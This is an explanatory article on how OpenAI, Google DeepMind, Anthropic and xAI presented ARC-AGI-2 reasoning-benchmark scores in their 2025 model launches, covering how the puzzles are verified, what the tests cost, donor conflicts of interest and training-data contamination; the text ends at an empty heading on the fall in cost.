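# How OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI presented ARC-AGI-2 scores in their 2025 model launches

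## What ARC-AGI-2 measures and how a score is verified

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles for testing how well AI systems reason about unfamiliar problems. In each puzzle, the solver looks at a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies that rule to a new grid. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize) released the benchmark on 24 March 2025. People can solve the puzzles without training, but the AI systems available that spring solved almost none.

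Over the rest of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all quoted ARC-AGI scores for their new models, and the best ARC-AGI-2 score announced at a launch rose from 15.9% in July to 54.2% in December. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) write in *ARC Prize 2025* that this made the benchmark an industry standard for AI reasoning, though they run it and so are not neutral. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 to accompany a definition of intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently. In 2024 he started ARC Prize with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier.

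### How a puzzle works

Here is a made-up puzzle in the same form, much smaller than most real ones. Each digit stands for a colour, and 0 is an empty cell.

```
Example 1    0 2 0 0 0       2 0 0 0 0
             0 0 0 0 0  -->  0 0 0 0 0
             0 3 0 0 0       0 0 0 0 3

Example 2    0 3 0 0 0       0 0 0 0 3
             0 0 0 0 0  -->  0 0 0 0 0
             0 0 0 2 0       2 0 0 0 0

New input    0 0 2 0 0
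             0 0 0 3 0  -->  ?
             0 2 0 0 0
```

Both examples fit a rule based on colour, in which every 2 slides to the left end of its row and every 3 slides to the right end. The first example also fits a rule based on position, in which the upper coloured cell slides to the left edge and the lower one to the right, but in the second example the upper cell slides right. Under the colour rule, the answer to the new input has a 2 at the left end of the top and bottom rows and a 3 at the right end of the middle row.

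A solver must produce the whole output grid, including its height and width, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Some puzzles have two or more new inputs, and a full solution must get all of them right. People and AI systems alike get two attempts at each new input. ARC Prize (2025) explained in its launch post that the examples in some puzzles can be read in more than one way, so a careful solver may need a second guess.

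Real puzzles use up to ten colours on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. They require no language or facts about the world, only notions that small children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. The difficulty comes from combining rules. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle that requires the solver to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit each one into a matching hole. In another, a larger version of the made-up puzzle above, the solver stacks shapes on the left or the right depending on the colour of their outlines. A third includes a key of small rectangles with holes, which shows what colour to give any shape with the same number of holes.

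ARC Prize chose these designs because many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles could be solved by brute force. In 2020, contestants together solved 49% of that version's private puzzles, mostly with programs that searched through large numbers of candidate rules. ARC Prize left the puzzles solved this way out of the new evaluation sets.

### The puzzle sets

ARC-AGI-2 has 1,360 puzzles, which ARC Prize divides according to who may see them.

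| Set | Puzzles | Who can see them | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, training | 1,000 | Anyone | Learning the format; developers may train models on them |
| Public, evaluation | 120 | Anyone | Developers' own tests |
| Semi-private | 120 | ARC Prize, and the servers of companies whose models it tests | Leaderboard scores for commercial models |
| Private | 120 | ARC Prize and a few trusted parties | Final ranking in the annual ARC Prize contest |

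The ARC-AGI-2 training set contains 1,000 puzzles, a mixture of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and new ones, according to the notes to the dataset, ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*. The launch post and *ARC-AGI-2*, by the research group Epoch AI, give the same figure. Chollet and colleagues, in their report on the 2025 contest, put the number at 400 and add that these puzzles came from ARC-AGI-1. That figure probably comes from the older benchmark, because the original ARC-AGI-2 paper gives no size for the new training set and mentions 400 training puzzles only for ARC-AGI-1.

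The semi-private set exists because models such as GPT-5 and Grok 4 run only on their makers' servers. ARC Prize has to send the puzzles there, so every test carries some risk of a leak. A contest entry can instead run offline on a machine that the organisers control, so its developers never see the private puzzles.

ARC Prize matched the three evaluation sets for difficulty, so that average human accuracy differs by no more than one percentage point across them. Outsiders can therefore roughly check for overfitting, where a model scores high because it was trained on similar material. A model that does much better on the public evaluation puzzles than on the semi-private ones has probably learned from the public ones.

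### The two human figures

Writers on ARC-AGI-2 quote human performance as either 100% or about 60%. Both numbers come from the same tests, which ARC Prize held in San Diego with 407 people. It paid each person $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every puzzle solved.

The human score is 100% because ARC Prize included a puzzle in the evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. It is not the score of any one person, or of a fixed team working through the whole test. The testers were members of the public, although The Decoder, a technology news site, credited the 100% to a panel of ten experts. Chollet and colleagues found no clear link between the testers' results and their experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles.

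The 60% figure is the average tester's score that ARC Prize reported at launch. Chollet and colleagues later published several versions of this average. Testers succeeded in 62% of their attempts across all the candidate puzzles, including those ARC Prize then discarded. For the puzzles it kept, the figure is 66% if every attempt counts equally and 75% if the results are grouped by puzzle. These averages probably understate what people can do when they try, because ARC Prize counted viewing a puzzle for more than five seconds as an attempt. A tester who looked briefly at a hard puzzle and left it to earn $5 on another was recorded as having failed it.

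A launch score looks very different depending on which figure it is compared with. A model that scores 54% is six points below the 60% average that ARC Prize first reported for testers, and 46 points below the 100% mark.

### How ARC Prize tests a model

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, in a version from late 2026, gives the fullest account of the procedure. ARC Prize first decides whether to test a model. It accepts commercial models from companies with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, reasoning that a business with many paying customers needs a model that is good at more than benchmarks.

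ARC Prize staff then write a configuration file with the model's name, the limits on how much text it may produce, and the levels of reasoning effort to test. Reasoning effort controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. ARC Prize often repeats the test at several levels, so one model can have several verified scores at very different prices, and a company can put the best one in its announcement.

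ARC Prize sends semi-private puzzles to a provider only after the provider agrees to keep none of the data. ARC Prize concedes that some data may still leak over time, and its main response is to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

ARC Prize bases the score on a single run over the 120 puzzles rather than an average of several runs, even though one puzzle changes the score by about 0.8 points. A run may cost at most $10,000, or roughly $83 a puzzle.

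By default, the model receives the puzzle and returns a grid without using any tools. It can't search the web, which could expose the hidden puzzles, or write and run code. ARC Prize can make exceptions if it declares them in the configuration file. This matters for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used code execution.

ARC Prize calculates the cost per task from the provider's public prices, regardless of what the provider spends on computing. It publishes the result within 30 days of a new model's release, or within 30 days of finishing the test if the model is already on sale. If ARC Prize tests a model before release, the company can decide whether to feature the score at launch, but it cannot keep a bad score off the leaderboard for long.

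Only part of this procedure is documented for 2025. The March 2025 launch post covers the semi-private set, the two attempts and the promise to report a cost with every score. By April, ARC Prize was testing models at different levels of reasoning effort, and by November it had a standard testing policy that its corporate donors had agreed to. The data agreement, the single run, the $10,000 cap, the default ban on tools, the use of retail prices and the 30-day limit come from the 2026 text. ARC Prize may well have followed these rules a year earlier, but the 2026 text is not enough to confirm it.

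### ARC Prize Verified and its donors

On 4 November 2025 ARC Prize (2025) announced ARC Prize Verified, a programme for verifying ARC-AGI scores. Companies had begun to use the scores in product launches, and start-ups were using them to raise money. ARC Prize objected that those who report their own scores choose their own puzzles and prompts, so nobody can compare the results fairly. It also argued that only a test on hidden puzzles can distinguish general reasoning from memory of the public ones. Under the programme, ARC Prize calls a score verified only if it measured the score itself on a hidden set, and the model's maker may then show a badge beside the score.

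ARC Prize also appointed four academics to oversee its methods: Todd Gureckis of New York University, Guy Van den Broeck of UCLA, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Vishal Misra of Columbia. In the announcement, ARC Prize promised that they would audit the process. Its 2026 policy describes only a high-level review that does not cover individual results, and it lists three of the four academics, without Van den Broeck.

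The same announcement welcomed donations from five AI labs without naming them. They were almost certainly the five AI companies listed among the supporters on ARC Prize's home page in late 2025: Google, xAI, Nous Research, Prime Intellect and Ndea. Google and xAI make models that ARC Prize scores, and Ndea is Chollet and Knoop's company. ARC Prize's donations page, *Contribute to Open AI Progress*, listed gifts of $100,000 from Google, $25,000 from Nous Research and $10,000 from Prime Intellect. AI Engineer, in *ARC Prize Foundation*, reported contributions of $2 million from Ndea and $1 million from xAI as of August 2026.

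Donations from the companies whose models it tests create a conflict of interest for ARC Prize. In January 2025, critics had already attacked another benchmark maker for being slow to disclose funding from OpenAI, as Slashdot reported in *AI Benchmarking Organization Criticized For Waiting To Disclose Funding From OpenAI*. ARC Prize disclosed its donors and said that donations don't affect testing or verification and that the new money would go to ARC-AGI-3, the next version of the benchmark. The 2026 policy also bars staff and board members with a personal interest in a lab from taking part in decisions about that lab's models.

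These assurances are stronger for the scoring than for the design of future tests. ARC Prize publishes its testing code and the models' answers to public puzzles, so an outsider can repeat the public tests and would notice if a donor's hidden-set score looked far too high by comparison. However, the donations page offered selected donors a place in advisory groups on the criteria for future benchmarks, and major donors possibly a seat on the board. That is hard to reconcile with the 2026 policy, which gives sponsors no special influence over how the benchmarks develop.

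### The o3 precedent

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on ARC-AGI-1 and joined the livestream at which OpenAI presented the result. The preview scored 76% at an estimated cost of $200 per puzzle and 88% at an estimated $20,000. The higher score was the first to pass the nominal human baseline, but its estimated cost per puzzle was twice what ARC Prize now allows for an entire run.

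The o3 that customers could use was a different, weaker system. When ARC Prize tested it in April 2025, it scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at medium reasoning effort. It scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the ARC Prize post quoted in *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. At high effort it failed to return answers to most puzzles, and ARC Prize left those runs off the leaderboard. Chollet and colleagues generally treat ARC-AGI-2 scores below 5% as noise, so the released o3 had shown no real ability on the new puzzles four months after the livestream.

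## Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, July to November 2025

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and announced a score of 15.9% on ARC-AGI-2. On its launch page, *Grok 4* (2025), xAI called this a record "for closed models", meaning models whose makers do not release the model files. It gave about 8.6% for the runner-up, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. On a test of 120 puzzles, these scores equal about 19 and 10 solved puzzles. xAI also said its score was eight percentage points above the previous high, although its own figures differ by 7.3 points.

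The score is for the standard Grok 4. xAI also launched Grok 4 Heavy, a $300-a-month version that runs several copies of the model in parallel and compares their answers. xAI quoted Heavy's results on mathematics and academic exams but gave no ARC-AGI figure for it.

### The livestream

xAI discussed ARC-AGI-2 in the second half of the launch livestream. The presenter was probably Jimmy Ba, whom Fortune (2025) credits with another remark by the same speaker. According to an error-prone transcript accompanying the podcast episode *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025), he said that xAI had asked users of X to name the hardest benchmark, the holy grail for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the answer was ARC-AGI. He gave Grok 4's score as 15.8%, called it the only model in three months to pass 10%, and said it had doubled Claude Opus 4's score. He then showed a chart of scores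 against costs and said that Grok 4 was in a league of its own.

Musk seems to have left this part of the presentation to his colleague. His best-known claims came earlier and concerned academic knowledge. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* reported that he first called Grok 4 smarter than almost all graduate students, a few minutes later said it was at PhD level in everything, and a minute after that said it was better than PhD level. He was discussing Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 specialist questions in subjects from classics to quantum chemistry. He limited the claims to academic questions and conceded that Grok 4 might at times lack common sense and had not yet discovered anything new.

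He had also said at the start of the show that Grok 4 could reason at superhuman levels. That claim is hard to reconcile with its ARC-AGI-2 result, since Grok 4 solved about 16% of the puzzles and ARC Prize's average tester solved about 60%. The concession about common sense fits the result much better.

xAI itself tied the benchmark to a general claim. In a post on X, it wrote that Grok 4's lead on ARC-AGI established it as the most intelligent AI to date. The score did show that Grok 4 was ahead of other commercial models on one kind of unfamiliar puzzle, but a ranking on 120 such puzzles can't settle which model is the most intelligent overall.

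### How ARC Prize checked the score

Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, told Scientific American how Grok 4 was tested, in *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. xAI contacted the foundation with its own results. ARC Prize then ran Grok 4 on puzzles that xAI did not have, confirmed the performance, and approved the slide that xAI showed in the livestream. The presenter said that Kamradt, who was in the audience, had previewed the model and verified it within the previous twelve hours.

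The article does not give the score xAI measured itself. A large drop in score from xAI's puzzles to ARC Prize's hidden ones would suggest overfitting.

ARC Prize published the result on 10 July. In a post reproduced in The Decoder's *Musk unveils Grok 4 as xAI's new AI model*, it wrote that Grok 4 had nearly doubled the commercial record and passed the best entry in that year's ARC Prize contest. This was a broader claim than xAI's, which was about closed models. ARC Prize added that scores below 10% were noisy, and that 15.9% showed nonzero fluid intelligence, meaning some ability to reason through new problems. By that standard, Claude Opus 4's 8.6% might have been mostly noise, though it is above the 5% threshold that Chollet and colleagues later used.

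Some coverage was unclear or wrong about who had measured the score. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the 15.9% among results from xAI's own tests. The Decoder gave the score as 16.2% in its text, directly above ARC Prize's post with 15.9%. The numerical differences are trivial, since even 15.8% and 16.2% are less than half a puzzle apart. Crediting the test to xAI matters more, because the ARC-AGI-2 score was one of the better-supported numbers in the launch.

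Other figures from that evening were less well supported. xAI had tested Grok 4 on Humanity's Last Exam internally, and the results had not appeared on the benchmark's leaderboard when Scientific American published its article. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* called some of the launch page's charts misleading. xAI had included scores that Grok 4 achieved with a programming tool on two mathematics contests that people are supposed to take by hand, and it had graded the model's answers to a third contest itself.

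### GPT-5 and the missing score

OpenAI released GPT-5 four weeks later, on 7 August 2025, and did not use the benchmark. The text of *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) covers mathematics, coding, health and images, but includes no score on either version of ARC-AGI for GPT-5 or for GPT-5 Pro, a version that reasons for longer. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives a fuller set of results, but none of the 29 rows in its tables is for ARC-AGI. The Decoder noted in *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* that OpenAI did not mention ARC Prize in its presentation either.

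ARC Prize tested GPT-5 anyway. At high reasoning effort, it scored 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2, roughly triple the released o3's score, at $0.73 per task. That is about 12 puzzles solved, compared with 19 for Grok 4. The gap between GPT-5 and Grok 4 was much smaller on ARC-AGI-1, where GPT-5 scored 65.7% at $0.51 per task and Grok 4 scored about 68% at about $1.

Musk quickly used the comparison, writing on X that "Grok 4 beats GPT-5 on ARC-AGI," as quoted in GameRevolution's *'ChatGPT 5 vs. Grok 5' Trend Explained Amid Elon Musk's Promise*. Deccan Chronicle's *Grok 4 Is Smarter Than GPT-5* reported that he also pointed to the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Both statements were correct. In a third post, he made the much broader claim that two weeks earlier, Grok 4 Heavy had already been smarter than GPT-5 was now. The leaderboard result doesn't support that claim, because it was for the standard Grok 4.

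GPT-5 trailed Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2 but scored higher on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* lists 150 points for GPT-5 and 147 for Grok 4, and GPT-5 ranked first of 136 models when it came out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made sweeping claims about GPT-5 without citing ARC-AGI-2, comparing the model to a team of PhD-level experts in the user's pocket, according to Fox Business' *Musk jabs at OpenAI, says Grok 4 Heavy 'smarter 2 weeks ago'*.

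Later in 2025, Musk made a bolder claim based on ARC-AGI results. He wrote that xAI now had a chance of reaching AGI with its next model, Grok 5, and that he had never thought so before, the news aggregator Briefly reported in *Elon Musk says xAI has a chance to reach AGI*. Two outside developers had achieved the results with refinement harnesses, software they built around Grok 4 to make it repeatedly propose, check and revise its answers. The best of these systems reached 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2 at $30.40 per task. According to TechRound, Musk pointed out that the results came from Grok 4 alone. The systems used no other model, but Grok 4 had scored little more than half as much without the added software.

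### The price of a solved puzzle

In July, the presenter had also praised Grok 4 for its "intelligence per dollar". ARC Prize's figures allow a rough check of this claim. Cost per task is the average price of one puzzle attempt, solved or not, so dividing it by the score gives the average price per solved puzzle.

For GPT-5, 120 attempts at $0.73 each cost about $88 and produced about 12 correct answers, or $7.40 per correct answer. Grok 4's cost is less certain. The Decoder reported $2 to $4 per task, while a later reading of ARC Prize's leaderboard put it at $2.17. At $2.17, 120 attempts cost about $260 and produced 19 correct answers, or $13.60 each. At The Decoder's figures, each correct answer cost about $12.60 to $25.

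| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task | Cost per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 15.9% | $2.17 | $13.60 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 9.9% | $0.73 | $7.40 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 4.4% | $0.20 | $4.50 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.5% | $0.03 | $1.20 |
| Grok 4 with a refinement harness | 29.4% | $30.40 | $103 |

By August, GPT-5 was thus the cheaper way to get a correct answer, partly because OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens (the small pieces of text by which providers bill) and xAI charged $15. That difference accounts for a factor of 1.5, but Grok 4 cost three times as much per puzzle. If output made up nearly all of the bill, Grok 4 must also have written about twice as much text, roughly 145,000 tokens per puzzle compared with GPT-5's 73,000.

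The measure has a serious flaw: it favors weak models, which cost little to run on the few easy puzzles they can solve. GPT-5 Nano ranks best in the table but solved only about three puzzles, and spending more on single attempts would not make it solve the hard ones. For someone who needs the harder puzzles solved, the extra cost is more informative. Grok 4 solved about seven more puzzles than GPT-5 for about $173 more, or $24 for each additional puzzle.

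### Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. In ARC Prize's test, it scored 13.6% on ARC-AGI-2, about three puzzles behind Grok 4, at a cost of roughly $0.80 per task. That is about $6 per solved puzzle, less than half of Grok 4's figure. Anthropic could have advertised the result as good value, but not as a record.

GPT-5.1 followed in November. Its usually quoted score on ARC-AGI-2 is 17.6%, slightly above Grok 4's, but a cost comparison on the older ARC-AGI-1 drew the attention. GPT-5.1 scored 72.8% on that benchmark at $0.67 per task, while the o3 preview of December 2024 had scored about 76% at an estimated $200 per task. Aigazine reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the 300-fold fall in cost "nuts" and said he had consistently underestimated how fast such prices drop.

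xAI released Grok 4.1 in the same month and does not seem to have promoted an ARC-AGI score for it. A forum post that tracked the leaderboard, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), listed results for GPT-5.1 and for Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper xAI model, but had nothing on Grok 4.1.

### Why a lab might leave the benchmark out

OpenAI's choices fit a pattern of presenting ARC-AGI scores when its own model led. It presented them in December 2024, when the o3 preview set a record, and again in December 2025, when GPT-5.2 had the highest score. It left them out of the GPT-5 launch in August 2025, when Grok 4 was ahead. Lack of time probably doesn't explain the omission, because ARC Prize had needed only about twelve hours to verify Grok 4.

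There are other plausible reasons, however. OpenAI built the GPT-5 launch around everyday usefulness, especially in writing, coding and health, and abstract grid puzzles have little to do with those. It may also have wanted to avoid a comparison with the o3 preview. GPT-5 scored 65.7% on ARC-AGI-1, at least ten points below both of the preview's scores, and explaining why would have meant discussing again how the preview differed from the o3 that customers received.

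OpenAI also published at least one weak result for GPT-5. Its tables for developers show GPT-5 slightly behind o3 on a test of airline customer service, at 62.6% to 64.8%. Those tables compare GPT-5 only with other OpenAI models, so an ARC-AGI-2 row would have shown a clear improvement without including Grok 4's higher score. Still, readers could have found that score on the public leaderboard within minutes.

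OpenAI probably used the benchmark selectively, though any explanation of its motive in August is a guess. The evidence that this was a habit across the industry is much weaker. Grok 4.1 may be a second example, but xAI had no published score for that model to leave out, and a company that never asks for a test may just have other priorities.

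## Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, November and December 2025

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new flagship model between 18 November and 11 December 2025, and each published an ARC-AGI-2 score for it. The announced scores rose from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro to 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro. ARC Prize measured all of them on its hidden puzzles, so they are fairly reliable, but the conditions and qualifiers that came with them make them harder to interpret.

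### Gemini 3

On 18 November Google released Gemini 3 Pro and announced Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that reasons for longer and that only safety testers could use at first. Pro scored 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2, or about 37 of the 120 puzzles, and Deep Think scored 45.1%, or about 54.

The launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025), discusses ARC-AGI-2 in only one of its two parts. In the opening note, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, called the model state of the art in reasoning but did not mention the benchmark. In the other part, Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who lead Google DeepMind, called Deep Think's score of 45.1% "unprecedented" and wrote that it demonstrated an ability to solve novel challenges. They added in brackets that Deep Think had used code execution and that ARC Prize had verified the score.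 This was a narrower claim than xAI's in July, when the company used ARC-AGI to call Grok 4 the most intelligent AI to date. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu did call Gemini 3 a big step towards AGI, but they did not base that on its ARC-AGI-2 score.

The scores for Pro and Deep Think are not directly comparable. Deep Think could write and run programs, which allows a model to test a rule on the example grids before it answers. Google attached the note about code only to Deep Think, so Pro presumably had no tools, which is ARC Prize's default rule. Deep Think also reasoned at far greater length. On one puzzle that both solved, ARC Prize (2025) counted 96 reasoning tokens for Pro and 138,000 for Deep Think.

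Google gave no score for Deep Think without code, or for Pro with it, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 14-point gap came from running code. *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) repeated the score and the note about code when Deep Think reached subscribers on 4 December. However, Doshi, a senior director of product management at Google, credited the result to "advanced parallel reasoning", which explores several hypotheses at once. That may well be the main cause, but the published scores don't separate its effect from that of running code.

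One day later, ARC Prize reviewed the year and named Claude Opus 4.5 the top verified commercial model, at 37.6%. This is puzzling, because Deep Think had scored higher and Google had labelled that score "ARC Prize Verified". The review quoted Deep Think's reasoning from ARC Prize's own Gemini 3 test but did not explain why it passed over the higher score.

The most likely explanation is that ARC Prize still treated Deep Think as a preview. In a June 2026 copy of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the notes describe results marked "preview" as unofficial and possibly based on incomplete testing. According to another note, ARC Prize had estimated one model's costs from Gemini 3 Pro's prices and planned to retest the model on release. That model is almost certainly Deep Think. If so, Google's launch post presented a result as verified when ARC Prize considered it provisional, and did not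 tell readers this.

### Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. It scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, or about 45 puzzles, with a reasoning limit of 64,000 tokens, at $2.20 per task.

Anthropic emphasized the benchmark much less than Google did. The text of *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* promotes the model for coding, agents and computer use and makes no claim about ARC-AGI-2. The company also focused on practical work in the press, where VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is here* quoted it on helping people with the parts of their jobs they would rather not do. Anthropic's leaders do not seem to have made any public claim about the ARC-AGI-2 score.

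Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which covers the model's abilities and safety tests, lists Opus 4.5's 37.6% beside 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, 17.6% for GPT-5.1 and 13.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The results table leaves out Deep Think. In the text, Anthropic called its scores on both versions of ARC-AGI state of the art "excluding 'deep thinking' models".

Neither record would stand without that exclusion. Deep Think was ahead of Opus 4.5 by 7.5 points on ARC-AGI-2 and by the same margin on ARC-AGI-1 (87.5% to 80.0%). Still, the exclusion is easy to defend, because Deep Think could use code, was not yet available to customers, and cost an estimated $44.26 per task on ARC-AGI-1, compared with $1.47 for Opus 4.5. But Anthropic omitted the qualifier from the caption to its ARC-AGI-2 chart, which describes Opus 4.5's score as the highest "among models tested".

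Anthropic wrote under its results table that every result is an average over five trials unless a footnote states otherwise. The ARC-AGI-2 row has no footnote, but the note almost certainly does not apply to it. Anthropic attributed the score to ARC Prize, which alone could run the hidden puzzles, and ARC Prize bases its scores on a single run, at least under its 2026 policy. A reader who took the note literally would overestimate how stable the 37.6% score is.

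The same document shows why outside measurement matters. On a financial analysis test, the evaluation company Vals AI measured 55.2% for Opus 4.5, while Anthropic got about 61% with the same settings. That difference of about six points is nearly as large as Opus 4.5's lead over Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, though nothing suggests that Anthropic did anything improper.

### What Opus 4.5 had trained on

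Anthropic also disclosed that Opus 4.5 had trained on puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI and Google offered no comparable information in their launch posts.

Anthropic issued a correction to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, dated the day of the launch. It had originally written that the model was trained only on ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. In fact, Anthropic had combined these with the public test puzzles, reshuffled them and trained the model on the new mixture. The original card also included a chart of ARC-AGI-1 scores on the public test set, so the model had been tested on puzzles from its own training pool. Anthropic replaced the chart with ARC Prize's scores on hidden puzzles.

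The correction applied only to ARC-AGI-1 and did not change the 37.6% score on ARC-AGI-2. Anthropic wrote that the model had not been trained specifically for ARC-AGI-2. This assurance is weaker than it may appear, because the two versions share a format and some public training puzzles. Opus 4.5 had therefore been trained on some of ARC-AGI-2's training puzzles through ARC-AGI-1, which ARC Prize allows.

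Some ARC-AGI-2 puzzles may also have entered the training data by accident. The data included public web pages up to May 2025, two months after ARC Prize had put the new public puzzles online. Anthropic filters out test material, but it conceded that the filters had failed for AIME, a mathematics contest. In one answer, Opus 4.5 added 27,903 to 32,768 and gave the total as 237. The sum is wrong, but 237 is the correct answer to the contest question, so the model had probably memorised it. None of this would have given Opus 4.5 the answers to ARC Prize's hidden puzzles, but it could have made the model more familiar with puzzles of that kind.

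### GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December and reported ARC-AGI-2 scores, which it had left out of the GPT-5 launch in August. *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) gives 52.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, the main reasoning model, and 54.2% for the more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro. These scores correspond to about 63 and 65 solved puzzles.

OpenAI compared the new models only with its own GPT-5.1, which scored 17.6%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* compared GPT-5.2 Thinking with Gemini 3 Pro and showed OpenAI's model ahead by 22 points. Its lead over Deep Think was about eight points.

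OpenAI described ARC-AGI-2 as a harder test that better isolates fluid reasoning, and wrote that GPT-5.2 Pro's score extended the model's ability to reason through novel, abstract problems. It also attributed the gains across its evaluations to better multi-step reasoning, greater accuracy with numbers and more reliable work on complex technical tasks. Multi-step reasoning fits the puzzles well, but the other two claims need support from OpenAI's mathematics and science results, because ARC-AGI-2 involves little arithmetic beyond counting and no technical knowledge.

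In posts reproduced in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, neither Sam Altman nor Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's products, mentioned ARC-AGI-2. Altman called GPT-5.2 the smartest generally available model in the world and praised its performance on office work, and Simo cited a test of professional tasks. The company's president, Greg Brockman, did promote ARC-AGI. Blockchain.News' *GPT-5.2 Pro Achieves SOTA on ARC-AGI with 390X Efficiency Boost* (2025) credits him and ARC Prize with the launch-day news about cost. TBPN Digest's *GPT-5.2 launches with major benchmark gains* (2025) reported that he also called reasoning models underrated. The figures beside that remark, a rise from 12% without reasoning to about 90% with it, are for ARC-AGI-1.

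OpenAI called GPT-5.2 Thinking's 52.9% a new state of the art "for chain-of-thought models", meaning models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It needed the qualifier because ARC Prize had, by 5 December, verified a score of 54% for a system from the start-up Poetiq, which had put a refinement harness around Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 Pro's 54.2% was effectively level with Poetiq's score, since the gap was smaller than one puzzle. The Decoder wrote that both GPT-5.2 models trailed Poetiq. Both did trail the score of over 60% that Poetiq reported on public puzzles, but only GPT-5.2 Thinking trailed Poetiq on the hidden puzzles.

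OpenAI wrote in a footnote that it had run both GPT-5.2 models at the maximum reasoning effort, called "xhigh". But its table marks GPT-5.2 Pro's ARC-AGI-2 score as "high", one level lower. Pro's ARC-AGI-1 score did come from the maximum setting.

Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize seems to have explained the difference, but the test probably kept timing out. ARC Prize's policy states that it sometimes can't complete a reasoning level for this reason, most often at the higher levels. It had already reported consistent timeouts earlier in 2025, in *Which AI reasoning model is best*. Epoch AI also ran into timeouts when it tested GPT-5.2 Pro on advanced mathematics, and had to enter the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website, according to its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. ARC Prize's $10,000 limit on a run is a less likely cause. The test cost about $1,900 at the high setting, so the maximum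 setting would have had to cost more than five times as much to exceed the limit.

OpenAI's results table for GPT-5.2 labels its two ARC-AGI rows "Verified", and ARC Prize confirmed those scores. On launch day, the developer and blogger Simon Willison described the main results as self-reported, including the 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2. His post, *GPT-5.2* (2025), was right about most of the table but not about the ARC-AGI rows. It even quoted an ARC Prize post saying that the organization had verified GPT-5.2 Pro's 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, from DeepLearning.AI, took both ARC-AGI-2 scores and their costs from ARC Prize's leaderboard.

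Willison also recorded that GPT-5.2's knowledge cutoff was the end of August 2025, while GPT-5.1's was September 2024, before ARC-AGI-2 existed. GPT-5.2's general training data could therefore have included the public puzzles, while GPT-5.1's probably could not. This may have contributed to the rise from 17.6% to 52.9%, but the cutoff dates don't show whether the puzzles were included or how much they would have helped on the hidden ones.

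### What the scores cost

The table uses ARC Prize's prices to extend the earlier comparison of Grok 4 and GPT-5. Deep Think is left out because its costs were provisional.

| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task | Cost per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | $0.81 | $2.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | $5.90 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, maximum effort | 52.9% | $1.90 | $3.60 |
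| GPT-5.2 Pro, high effort | 54.2% | $15.72 | $29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | $31 | $57 |

GPT-5.2 Thinking is the best option for anyone who wants the harder puzzles solved. It solved about 26 more puzzles than Gemini 3 Pro for about $130 more, or $5 per additional puzzle. In the summer, moving from GPT-5 to Grok 4 had cost about $24 per additional puzzle. GPT-5.2 Pro cost about $1,660 more to run than Thinking and solved only one or two more puzzles, a difference so small that it may be luck on a single run.

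*OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* wrongly gives GPT-5.1's cost as $17.60 per task and concludes that GPT-5.2 was cheaper as well as better. GPT-5.1 could write at most 128,000 tokens per answer, at $10 per million, so two maximum-length answers would cost about $2.60. The $17.60 figure is probably the model's score, 17.6%, copied by mistake.

### The 390-fold fall in cost

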